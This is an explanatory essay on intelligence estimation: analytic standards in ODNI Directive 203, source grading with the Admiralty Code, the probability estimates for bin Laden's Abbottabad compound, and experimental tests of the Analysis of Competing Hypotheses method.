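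The WMD Commission comes closer to this than its harsh verdict suggests. It thought the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about how little they knew, but it did not blame them for suspecting Iraq or for failing to learn what only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew.

For biological weapons, Jervis's argument is persuasive. Suppose an analyst had thought, from Iraq's record alone, that there was a 70% chance of an active programme. If she took Curveball for a sound witness, with a likelihood ratio of 20, she would reach 98%. If she had noticed the wall, the hangover and the lack of access, she might have given him a ratio of 1.5 and reached 78%. She would have been wrong in both cases, but a president who hears 78% knows that there is a real chance of going to war over weapons that do not exist. (The directives that the agencies adopted after Iraq require analysts to report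 such uncertainty.)

The argument is much weaker for nuclear weapons. In December 2000 the agencies still thought that Iraq had taken no major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme, and the CIA changed its mind because of the tubes. The WMD Commission describes their purpose as a largely technical question on which the important facts "were known or knowable". A fair comparison of the two hypotheses would have favoured rockets. The CIA has said that without the tubes it would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The State Department's bureau had the same evidence in October 2002 and saw no compelling case for that conclusion.

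Jervis's defence also applies better to October 2002 than to March 2003. By then, UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since the autumn, with access to the sites the agencies suspected. About two weeks before the invasion, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, no nuclear activity in the rebuilt buildings that had caused concern, and no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets.

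## US analytic standards and the estimate on bin Laden's compound

In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress had created in 2004 to oversee the American intelligence agencies, issued new rules for analysts, called Intelligence Community Directive 203. A main reason for the rules was the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. Four years later, analysts had to tell President Barack Obama how likely it was that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ran from about 40% to 95%. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) recounts Obama's complaint that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion".

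### What Directive 203 requires

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the revised directive, sets nine "tradecraft standards" for analysts' reports. Five cover relevance to the reader, clear argument, changes from earlier judgments, accuracy and the use of graphics. The other four cover sources, assumptions, alternative hypotheses and uncertainty, which analysts had handled worst in their work on Iraq.

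Analysts have to identify the sources behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality, such as access, motive, bias, expertise, the age of the information and the possibility of deception. Analysts who called an informant "credible", as the agencies did with Curveball, would also have to tell readers that nobody had confirmed his access to the germ factories.

Analysts must also distinguish between reported intelligence, their own assumptions and their conclusions. If an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, they must state it, explain what would follow if it were wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their judgment. An analyst who assumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons would have had to explain what the inspectors' failure to find any would mean if that assumption were wrong.

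The standard on alternatives requires analysts to identify and assess other plausible hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is great or an improbable event would have serious consequences. This partly overlaps with Heuer's procedure, but analysts don't have to draw a matrix or ask how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. They could therefore comply by briefly describing a rival explanation and then dismissing it.

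### Likelihood and confidence

The standard on uncertainty requires analysts who express a probability in words to use one of two sets of seven terms. ODNI strongly discourages them from mixing the sets, and those who do must add a note that the terms mean the same thing.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
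| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

*Likelihood* is how probable an event or development is. *Confidence* is how good the basis for a judgment is, which includes the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Someone tossing a fair coin can give heads a 50% chance with high confidence. Someone predicting a boxing match between two strangers may also say 50%, but with low confidence.

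The directive bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A reader who sees "we have high confidence that an attack is likely" may think the attack is almost certain. The reporter writing about the swimming pool could comply by writing that the pool will probably close, then saying in a second sentence that her confidence is low because she has only one source.

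Probability and confidence are still connected. An analyst who puts a probability at 99% can hardly add that her confidence is low, because weak evidence should have kept her estimate lower. In experiments, both analysts and laypeople have treated the two as related.

The scale has critics on both sides. Friedman and Zeckhauser thought an earlier version was too coarse. They pointed out that "remote" could mean one chance in ten, a hundred or a million, and that these differences matter a great deal for a nuclear attack. The numbers added in 2015 only partly solve this problem, because the scale has no term for anything below 1%. "Likely" is also broad, covering odds from about 1.2 to 1 up to 4 to 1.

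A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments argues the opposite in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, saying that only a tiny percentage of them used the directive's framework. The analyst thinks seven categories are too many and that analysts would use four more often. But the article's claim that the scale makes analysts work in steps of five percentage points is exaggerated, since four of the seven ranges are 15 or 25 points wide. Broad categories also seem to lose information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and several colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics to such categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and the forecasts consistently became less accurate.

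ODNI also uses the nine standards to grade finished reports, which works only if different graders give similar scores. When fifteen people scored 64 reports on made-up problems, their individual scores were unreliable, but the average scores of small groups were much more consistent. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes similar tests on reasoning problems that contained all the information needed to solve them. Real intelligence problems seldom contain all the information needed, so graders would probably agree less about real reports. Even if graders agreed, that would not show that the reports they score highly are more often right.

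### Citing sources, and the rules since 2015

A companion rule, ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source, with enough detail for a reader to find the original. They should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form, and describe anything that affects its quality. ODNI also strongly encourages them to summarize the whole body of sources, saying which matter most and which meaningfully corroborate or contradict one another.

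These rules address circular reporting. An analyst who traces three reports about uranium from Niger should find that all three rest on one set of documents. But she can trace a claim only as far as the service that supplied it allows. The endnote for a foreign service's report need only name the country, so reports attributed to two countries could still come from the same informant.

Both directives remain in force. ODNI approved amendments to Directive 203 in June 2023, and a supplementary standard from December 2024 covers the citation of public and commercial material, including AI output. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included both directives and the standard in April 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no revision of either directive in 2025 or 2026, but this is weak evidence because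 the list also omits the 2023 amendments to Directive 203.

People disagree, however, about how to apply the rules. An opinion article, The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, reports that the CIA retracted or revised 19 reports in early 2026, after a presidential advisory board reviewed hundreds of reports. The CIA said it was removing bias and restoring objectivity. It released three of the 19 in redacted form, and several former officials who read them questioned its reasons. Directive 203 requires analysts to be objective and independent of politics, but if graders disagree as much as the fifteen-person experiment suggests, one panel's verdict can't establish that a report failed to meet this requirement.

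### Grading sources from A to F

Directive 203 applies to finished analysis. For single reports, NATO and other organizations use an older system called the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. A letter grades the source, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). A number grades the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources, in the older wording) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean the grader cannot judge, so a new source gets an F at first, even if it is excellent.

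According to the rules that Dragos reproduces, graders must consider reliability and credibility independently. This makes sense if the credibility grade records how plausible the claim is apart from its source. The pool reporter could grade the lifeguard as fairly reliable and the closure as doubtful, since most such rumours prove wrong. If she raised the claim's grade because she trusted him, combining the two grades would count his reliability twice. The system's definitions don't make this clear, and many users take the credibility grade to mean the probability that the information is true, which should depend partly on who supplied it.

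The definitions also favour information that agrees with what an agency already believes. Graders give a 5 to a report that positively contradicts earlier information or conflicts markedly with a target's established behaviour. In 2002, a report that Iraq had destroyed its weapons would have fitted this description. Under the older wording, graders need only find that information came from a different source than the existing reports to give it a 1. Two exiles with the same motive would count as different sources even though they aren't independent.

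Tests have found that people struggle to use the two scales separately. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Matching grades can be correct, since reliable sources do tend to supply true information. But later work suggested that graders were judging the information's credibility by the source's reputation, in which case the second grade adds little to the first.

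Readers of the grades can also be inconsistent. In 1975 Michael Samet gave US Army captains pairs of camps, each with a graded report of a coming attack, and asked which camp was more likely to be attacked. In a separate task the captains put a probability on each combination of grades. In about a third of cases, the probabilities either contradicted the captain's earlier choice or were equal for the two reports. Officers who read the same grades differently from one task to the next can't be expected to agree reliably with each other.

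Researchers asked 74 Canadian and British analysts, and then 175 members of the public, to judge the same combinations of grades twice. People were most consistent on moderately mismatched grades such as A3, and no more consistent on matching grades than on sharply conflicting ones such as A5. Before that, a 2023 experiment by Mandel and colleagues had appeared to show that conflicting grades cause the most trouble, but it scored discrepancies differently, and its result may have come from that scoring method. Analysts and the public judged in much the same way, so experience as an analyst seems to have made little difference.

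Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such systems mask analysts' subjectivity rather than guide it. They would replace the all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. They also suggest that so many reports receive a B2 because the grade presents the information as valuable without making the grader look overconfident or uncritical.

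### The evidence in Abbottabad

The CIA found the compound by following a man it believed had once been bin Laden's courier. He had told someone by telephone that he was "with the same people as before". He might have meant that he was working for al-Qaeda again, or the analysts might have misunderstood him. On the night of the raid, American officials told reporters that the compound was much larger than its neighbours, with walls 12 to 18 feet high and no telephone or internet connection, and that the residents burned their rubbish. The size and makeup of a family living there matched what the CIA expected of bin Laden's household.

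Nobody had a clear picture of bin Laden at the compound. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that it could have belonged to another senior terrorist, a drug dealer or some other wealthy recluse. The high walls and burnt rubbish made an ordinary family less likely, but a drug dealer might have taken the same precautions. The courier's link to al-Qaeda counted against a drug dealer, though not against another terrorist. The family living there did more to distinguish bin Laden from the alternatives, since few other fugitives would have had a household like his.

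Analysts and officials went through about 40 reviews of the intelligence, including one by a "Red Team", a group assigned to question the case. Shortly before the raid, the National Counterterrorism Center, a separate body under ODNI, also reviewed the evidence, according to Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012). In March, Obama had gathered several advisers to discuss the odds. According to accounts that WUSF (2014) summarized in an interview with Friedman, the CIA's lead analyst put the probability at 90% or 95%, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, at 60%, and other analysts at 40%. In Mark Bowden's account, which Friedman and Zeckhauser cite, most people put it at about 80% and some as low as 30%.

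### Why the estimates cannot be multiplied

Four people who give probabilities of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% may not be four independent sources. If each had started from even odds and then examined a separate, independent piece of evidence, their estimates could be converted into likelihood ratios and multiplied.

| Estimate | Who gave it | Likelihood ratio, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | The CIA's lead analyst | 19 |
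| 80% | Most of those present | 4 |
| 60% | Morell | 1.5 |
| 40% | The sceptical reviewers | 0.67 |

The product is 76, which means odds of 76 to 1, or a probability of almost 99%. That is higher than anyone in the room estimated, even though two of the four had serious doubts. The average of the four estimates is 69%.

Multiplying the estimates is a mistake because the four people had the same evidence. "We are all looking at the same things," said Morell, who attributed the disagreement to past experience. His own, which included the mistaken assessments of Iraq, had made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial information. Each estimate was a different reading of the courier's call, the walls and the family, so multiplying them counts this evidence four times. If ten analysts read the same file and each said 80%, multiplying their odds would give about a million to one, with no evidence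 beyond that file.

The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. If all four had begun with a 10% chance that bin Laden was there, even an estimate of 40% would count as evidence in favour, because it is higher. Multiplying the evidence from all four would then give a probability of more than 99.99%.

Averaging analysts' estimates is a mistake when the analysts have separate evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country has been secretly importing arms and raises her estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40%. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that each would presumably have gone higher if they had known what the other knew. If the two discoveries are independent given each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios are about 8.1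 and 12.7, and together they raise the probability to 84%, far above the 35% average.

Most groups fall between these extremes. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Jonathan Baron and colleagues explain that when each forecaster knows something the others don't, the average of their forecasts tends to be too cautious, and moving it towards 0 or 100%, whichever is nearer, makes it more accurate. For the Abbottabad estimate, this correction should have been small because the advisers had seen the same intelligence, though they may have noticed different things in it.

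### How the president should have used the spread

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single probability. They ask the reader to imagine two urns that look identical, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn without knowing which is which has a 60% chance of drawing a red marble. Similarly, someone who finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally plausible should act as if the probability were 60%. Any other figure would mean that she gave one estimate more weight. If she thinks the higher estimate is twice as credible, she should use 67%.

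The equally weighted average of the four estimates in the table is 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that Obama, who settled on about 50%, gave too much weight to the lowest figures. They suggest this is because people often prefer known odds to unknown ones and shade their estimates towards caution, and because people tend to fall back on 50-50 when a question is complicated.

In their view, caution should affect the decision but not the probability. Otherwise a cautious adviser would understate the chance that bin Laden was in the compound, to avoid disappointment, but overstate the chance of a terrorist attack, to avoid being caught unprepared. A president can think it 69% likely that bin Laden is there and still call off the raid because the consequences of failure would be too serious.

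Equal weights are only a starting point. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the Red Team's estimate of 40% because the team was told to be sceptical. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. They also mention the suspicion that the lead analyst was affected by confirmation bias after a long pursuit. Leaving out both estimates gives 70%, almost the same as the original average.

Whether to discount the Red Team's estimate depends on how the team reached it. If its members would have reported a low figure whatever the evidence, their estimate had little value, like the White House's denials during Watergate. But if a team examines the evidence afresh, and would have reported a high figure had the case been strong, its estimate may deserve more weight than those of people who have spent years on the case. An official who receives a sceptical estimate should therefore ask whether the team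 was told to argue a side or to reach its own view.

John Kay disagrees with the whole approach. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, he argues that when Obama called the question "50-50", he meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5. Obama's remark that the figures "disguised uncertainty" fits this reading, though a week after the raid he told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55-45 situation".

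Kay may well be right about what Obama meant. But a president who doesn't know whether bin Laden is there still has to choose, and whether a raid is worth its risks depends on how likely it is to find its target. The difference between 50% and 69% matters only if the president's threshold for ordering the raid lies between them. If Obama required 60%, for example, he would have ordered the raid at 69% but not at 50%, whereas if he required only 40%, he would have ordered it at either figure. Obama ordered the raid, and on 2 May 2011 American forces found and killed bin Laden in the compound. Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that a good outcome does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

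A single figure doesn't show how firm an estimate is, and the spread of opinions was a poor way to convey it. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report an estimate's "responsiveness", or how far new information might move it within a given time. They describe several situations in which the estimate starts at 70%. In one, the analysts have run out of ways to learn more, and after a month their estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%. In another, there is a 15% chance of learning within the month that bin Laden is definitely absent, a 35% chance of learning that he is definitely there, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. A president has much more reason to wait in the second situation.

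The possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one. In the second situation, a 35% chance of rising to 100%, a 50% chance of staying at 70% and a 15% chance of falling to 0% average out to 70%. Analysts who expect their estimate to rise should therefore raise it now. The same rule explains why low confidence is hard to reconcile with a probability of 99%. An analyst at 99% can have at most a 2% chance of later falling to 50%, because a higher chance would pull the average below 99% even if the estimate otherwise rose to 100%.

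The usual confidence levels can mislead someone deciding whether to wait. By April 2011 few analysts seem to have had high confidence in the evidence, which might suggest gathering more, but they may have already exhausted nearly every way to do so. Each week of delay also gave bin Laden another chance to discover that he was being watched.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

The raid proved the lead analyst right, but one case can't show whether the analyst's estimates are trustworthy in general. That requires comparing many estimates with what happened. Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the events they give a 70% chance of happening occur about 70% of the time. They also need to *discriminate*, or give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly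 calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014). Calibration and discrimination were both very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, where they would have been least informative. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were too close to 50%, as if they had given a 75% chance to events that happened 90% of the time. Moving the forecasts closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the error.

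The Canadian analysts were underconfident, which is the opposite of the error over Iraq. They were more underconfident when forecasts were difficult or mattered more to policy. They may have been protecting themselves, since a confident mistake on an important subject draws more blame than a vague one. But the Canadian result doesn't show that agencies elsewhere are equally good. It also concerns forecasts, whose outcomes usually become known. The questions about Iraq's weapons and who lived in the Abbottabad compound concerned present facts that somebody may have been trying to hide, and agencies often never learn the answers to such questions.

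American reports are harder to score, because many state no numerical probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser cite work by Paul Lehner and colleagues, who inferred probabilities from the wording and found that estimates of about 50% were especially inaccurate. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Stastny and Lehner compared intelligence reports with a prediction market inside the American agencies, where many analysts combined their forecasts by trading on the outcomes. Five analysts inferred a probability from each report, and the market was significantly more accurate than these inferred probabilities.

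The comparison depends on whether the five readers correctly understood what the reports' writers meant. The readers had given their own forecasts before reading, and the probabilities they later attributed to the reports correlated strongly with those forecasts, so some of the error may have been the readers' own. But their personal forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, and became slightly more accurate after they read the reports. The reports apparently contained useful information, even though the readers could not turn their wording into accurate probabilities.

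## Experiments on the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

American and British agencies came to teach Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) widely, mostly because it looked sensible. In a 2009 handbook, the US government called it "a highly effective technique" for large amounts of data, but Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) point out in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that the handbook cited no evidence for this. Psychologists have published only about half a dozen controlled experiments on ACH, and most found little or no benefit.

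The experiments provide evidence on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, whether it makes judgments more accurate or more coherent, and whether people who try to use it follow its steps. Coherent judgments obey the rules of probability; for example, the chances they give to all the possible answers add up to 100%. The answers to these questions can differ, since an analyst might stop favouring a pet theory and still combine the evidence badly.

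### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

The first direct test used a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa, which nobody has conclusively explained. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) gave three possible explanations to 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts: a crewman had rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. All 24 read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and, after each batch, divided 100 points among the explanations.

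Twelve randomly chosen participants completed a tutorial on ACH, then rated each item of evidence against all three explanations as they read it. The other twelve read the evidence and filled in a matrix only at the end. The first two batches contained nothing against any explanation and favoured the ramming and planted-device explanations. Contradicting evidence came later, and by the end the friction explanation had the best ratio of support to contradiction.

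Participants generally recognized when evidence counted against the hypothesis they currently favoured, but they gave it less weight than evidence in its favour. ACH reduced this bias only among those who had never worked as analysts. The experiment compared two methods and two levels of experience, with only about six people in each combination, so the difference between analysts and others could easily be due to chance. The team published the experiment in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, and later papers usually cite it under his name.

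Lehner had already found the same bias in professionals in a 1989 study, which Cheikes and colleagues describe. Pairs of US Army intelligence analysts estimated which route an enemy would take, then received 45 further reports. Their confidence in their estimate tended to rise whichever route they had first chosen. They gave less weight to contradictory reports and sometimes dismissed them as deliberate deception, much as Bagley's colleagues did with sources who supported Nosenko.

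Later tests of ACH found no reduction in bias. Martha Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people received the evidence. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Some students learned about ACH, and the rest received general information about biases. Each student then chose six of 24 questions to investigate.

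Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him. They also rated the exonerating evidence as more important, and both became less convinced of his guilt. ACH made no difference, but this is only limited evidence against it, because neither group showed the bias that ACH is meant to correct and the comparison group had also received a warning about bias. The experiment can't show how ACH would affect someone determined to convict.

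It is also unclear how common confirmation bias is among analysts. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. They received matrices with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. The researchers had arranged the marks so that participants' choices would show which evidence they had counted. About 66% weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% looked only at the evidence for it and 15% only at the evidence against it.

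This suggests that most analysts don't simply ignore contradictions once somebody has labelled them. But the hypotheses were called A and B, and the participants had no reason to prefer either. In the Nosenko case, the biased officers had believed in a plot for years and had to decide for themselves what each new fact meant.

### Are the judgments more accurate?

In an early experiment by Folker (1999), ACH helped intelligence analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another, according to Cheikes and colleagues.

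Mandel and colleagues ran a more precise test with 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, took their organization's ACH course before the experiment and used the method's eight steps during it. The others took the course afterwards and could work however they liked.

The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common twelve characteristics were in each tribe, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language, and which of these characteristics the man had. They were told to assume that a truth serum had made his answers reliable. The last column below gives the correct probabilities, calculated with Bayes' rule assuming that the characteristics are independent of one another within each tribe. The middle column gives the probabilities if all four tribes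 were equally large.

| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability from the characteristics alone | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

The analysts who used ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, and the others by 21 points. The difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

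Neither group did well. Random numbers would have been off by 33 points on average, and an analyst who ignored all twelve characteristics and repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by about 10.

Much of the error arose because the analysts' four probabilities, which should have added up to 100%, averaged a total of 154% in the comparison group and 177% in the ACH group. When people judge several possibilities one at a time, they tend to find some support for each and rate each as too likely. After Mandel and colleagues adjusted the figures to add up to 100%, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

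Mandel and colleagues also checked how well the analysts ranked the hypotheses, because supporters might answer that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses rather than put numbers on them. The average correlation with the correct order was 0.29 for the analysts who used ACH and 0.24 for the others. Both figures are low, and the difference between them is negligible.

ACH did help analysts with one part of the task, which was rating how useful each characteristic was for identifying the man's tribe. The ratings of analysts who had used ACH had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 in the comparison group. Heuer wanted to teach this skill when he told analysts to read across the rows and look for diagnostic evidence.

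Yet the people who were best at rating the characteristics were also more accurate about the tribes only in the comparison group, not in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues had not expected this. They tentatively suggest that ACH directs attention to each item of evidence but then gives analysts a poor rule for combining the items.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined what the same 50 analysts had written while working on the problem, and found that those using ACH were also less likely to take the tribes' shares of the population into account. Ignoring the shares would have been a serious mistake, because the characteristics alone point to the Acanda, who are in fact the least likely tribe. The mistake is easy to make because the matrix has no column for starting odds.

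The 2018 and 2019 papers describe the same analysts doing the same task on the same afternoon, although the papers are sometimes cited as two findings against ACH. If random assignment happened to put the weaker analysts in the ACH group, this would have affected the results in both papers.

### Doubtful and repeated evidence

Real informants may not tell the truth, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on evidence of varying reliability. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases. In each case, a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Participants first saw a background check in which one of the two answers was rated "likely" or "highly likely". They then saw the opinions of two informants who had not spoken to each other. Each report carried a grade from the Admiralty Code.

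A random half of the participants rated the evidence in a matrix and added up inconsistency scores, following the rules of a widely used ACH program. The rest judged the cases without any set method.

The cases were fictional and had no true answer, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. They could instead calculate what each participant ought to conclude from that person's own estimates, given at the start, of how likely a report with each grade was to be correct. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75% and thinks an F3 informant is right 55% of the time and an A1 informant 95% of the time. If the background check and the F3 informant both point to a street artist, the odds on that answer are 3 × (55/45), or about 3.7 to 1. If the A1 informant then says the suspect is a gang member, the odds fall by a factor of 19, and the probability that he is a street artist drops to 16%.

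Participants in both groups missed the figures implied by their own assumptions by about 31 percentage points, and ACH did not reduce the error. Their judgments were much too cautious. Even after the researchers adjusted each pair of answers to add up to 100%, the judgments lay on average only 13 points from 50%, when the participants' assumptions implied a distance of 33 points.

ACH also did not make the analysts more consistent, although structured techniques are supposed to be more consistent than intuition. The six cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair had the same evidence pointing in opposite directions, so the answers should have mirrored each other. They were off by 22 points in the ACH group and 18 in the comparison group, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

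The matrices showed that participants gave weight to uninformative reports, which may be one thing that went wrong. If an informant is right only half the time, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should count equally for both hypotheses. Participants still rated such reports as favouring whatever the informant had said, with about 30% of the effect of a perfectly reliable report. Karvetski and Mandel observe that three worthless informants might therefore cancel out one excellent informant. The comparison group may have made the same mistake, but they did not fill in matrices that would have recorded it.

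Karvetski and Mandel also describe a related experiment, which they published with Daniel Irwin in 2020, that is more troubling for anyone worried about circular reporting. Two pieces of evidence in it were perfectly correlated, so anyone who knew one already knew the other. People using ACH tended to rate them as if they were independent. They did this even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious, perhaps because they saw a familiar pattern and copied the marks from one row to the next.

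Heuer's steps don't include a way to handle evidence that is not independent. An analyst who entered the three reports about uranium from Niger in separate rows would have counted one set of forged documents three times, and the neat layout might have made the case look stronger.

### The objection to counting inconsistencies

Some later versions of ACH turn Heuer's count of inconsistencies into a formula. Analysts score each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative scores. This rule can give the wrong answer even if the analyst has judged every item correctly.

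Suppose the reporter investigating the swimming pool has narrowed the possibilities to permanent closure (H1) and closure for repairs (H2), and considers them equally likely. She finds four facts that are independent of one another given each hypothesis.

| Evidence | If the pool is closing for good (H1) | If it is closing for repairs (H2) | Likelihood ratio for H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council's website still lists swimming classes | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
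| The café has renewed its drinks order | 48% | 60% | 0.8 |
| The council has advertised for a lifeguard | 24% | 30% | 0.8 |
| The council has cancelled its chlorine contract | 60% | 3% | 20 |

If she marks each fact as inconsistent with the hypothesis that makes it less probable, H1 has three inconsistencies and H2 has one, so the count favours repairs. But the joint likelihood ratio is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 20, or 10.24, so Bayes' rule gives odds of about 10 to 1 that the pool is closing for good. Even if she scores the chlorine contract as −2, H1 has −3 and H2 has −2, so the method still favours repairs. She would need fourteen facts as weak as the first three to outweigh the contract.

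ACH does not define "inconsistent", so the result depends on which facts each analyst considers inconsistent with a hypothesis. A careful analyst might think that a fact with a probability of 40% under one hypothesis and 50% under the other is hardly inconsistent with either. If she left the three weak items unmarked, the count would give the right answer.

Mandel and colleagues show how much this can matter. Imagine three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and that three items count more heavily against B. All three give A a score of −5. They differ only in how readily they use −2. One of them gives B three scores of −2, for a total of −6, and so ranks A first. Another uses −2 twice and −1 once, which produces a tie. The third uses only −1, gives B a total of −3, and ranks B first. (The paper attributes the first and last rankings to the wrong analysts,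 but the point stands.)

The formula also discards supporting evidence. In another of their examples, hypothesis A is highly consistent with four items and highly inconsistent with one. Hypothesis B is consistent with one item, slightly inconsistent with another and neutral on the other three. Because A's total is −2 and B's is −1, the formula ranks B above A. If, for illustration, the five grades from highly inconsistent to highly consistent stand for probabilities of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, then A is almost three times as probable as B.

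The formula seems to be based on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Mandel and colleagues reply that intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as "this country is developing a nuclear weapon", which a single conflicting fact rarely rules out.

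The objection applies less to Heuer's original procedure than to the versions that tally scores, because Heuer treated the count as a rough guide and left the decision to the analyst. In the Nosenko matrix, the count and the probabilities rank the three hypotheses the same way. But an analyst who follows Heuer's advice to concentrate on inconsistencies could still misjudge the evidence about the swimming pool unless she also asks how strong each inconsistency is.

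### Do people follow the steps?

Analysts seem to share these doubts about the formula. According to Dhami and colleagues' summary of the 2019 paper, most of the British analysts who had just learned ACH counted the evidence for each hypothesis, even though the method told them to consider only the evidence against it. Their final conclusions were also less likely to match the judgments they had reached just before, although the sample was small.

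Meanwhile, 80% of the comparison group rearranged the information into an ACH-style matrix without being told to. Most of the analysts in both groups therefore wrote out the hypotheses and evidence side by side, which may be one reason the groups' results were so similar. The experiment could show whether the training and the remaining steps were useful, but it provides little evidence on whether using a matrix is better than not using one.

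By contrast, only about a third of the law students who had learned ACH reported using the matrix, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100. If two thirds of a group ignore the central part of a method, their results are better evidence of how attractive the method is than of how well it works. An agency deciding whether to pay for training would still want to know whether people are likely to use the method.

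Dhami and colleagues suggest that Heuer may have drawn the matrix the wrong way round. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence in one of three layouts: hypotheses across the top as in ACH, hypotheses down the side, or plain text. Hypothesis A had more support than B but also far more evidence against it, so anyone who looked only at support would choose A. With the ACH layout, 62% chose A, compared with 67% with plain text and only 39% with the hypotheses down the side.

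The researchers think it is easier to read along a line and take in everything about one hypothesis before moving on to the next. Heuer chose his layout to discourage reading this way. The participants had no training in ACH and received completed matrices, so the experiment tested only the layout, and it used only two hypotheses. Still, the results are evidence against the belief that the ACH layout alone protects people from confirmation bias.

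The same paper provides weak evidence that looking only for contradictions may make analysts less responsive to the credibility of sources. The Dutch analysts also did a task in which the better-supported hypothesis turned out to rest on less credible sources. Of those who weighed evidence on both sides, 98% changed their answer when they learned this. Only a third did so among those who looked only at evidence against each hypothesis, as the ACH formula requires, but that group had just nine people, so the exact figure means little.

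### Recalibration and averaging

Even if ACH doesn't make judgments more accurate, an agency can still correct them afterwards. Mandel and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the probabilities that their 50 analysts had given.

They began by replacing each analyst's four figures with the closest set that adds up to 100%. If an analyst gives 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 20 points too high, so the method takes 5 points from each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error for all the analysts from 23 to 15 points. Dividing each figure by the total, which is even simpler, reduced it to 13.

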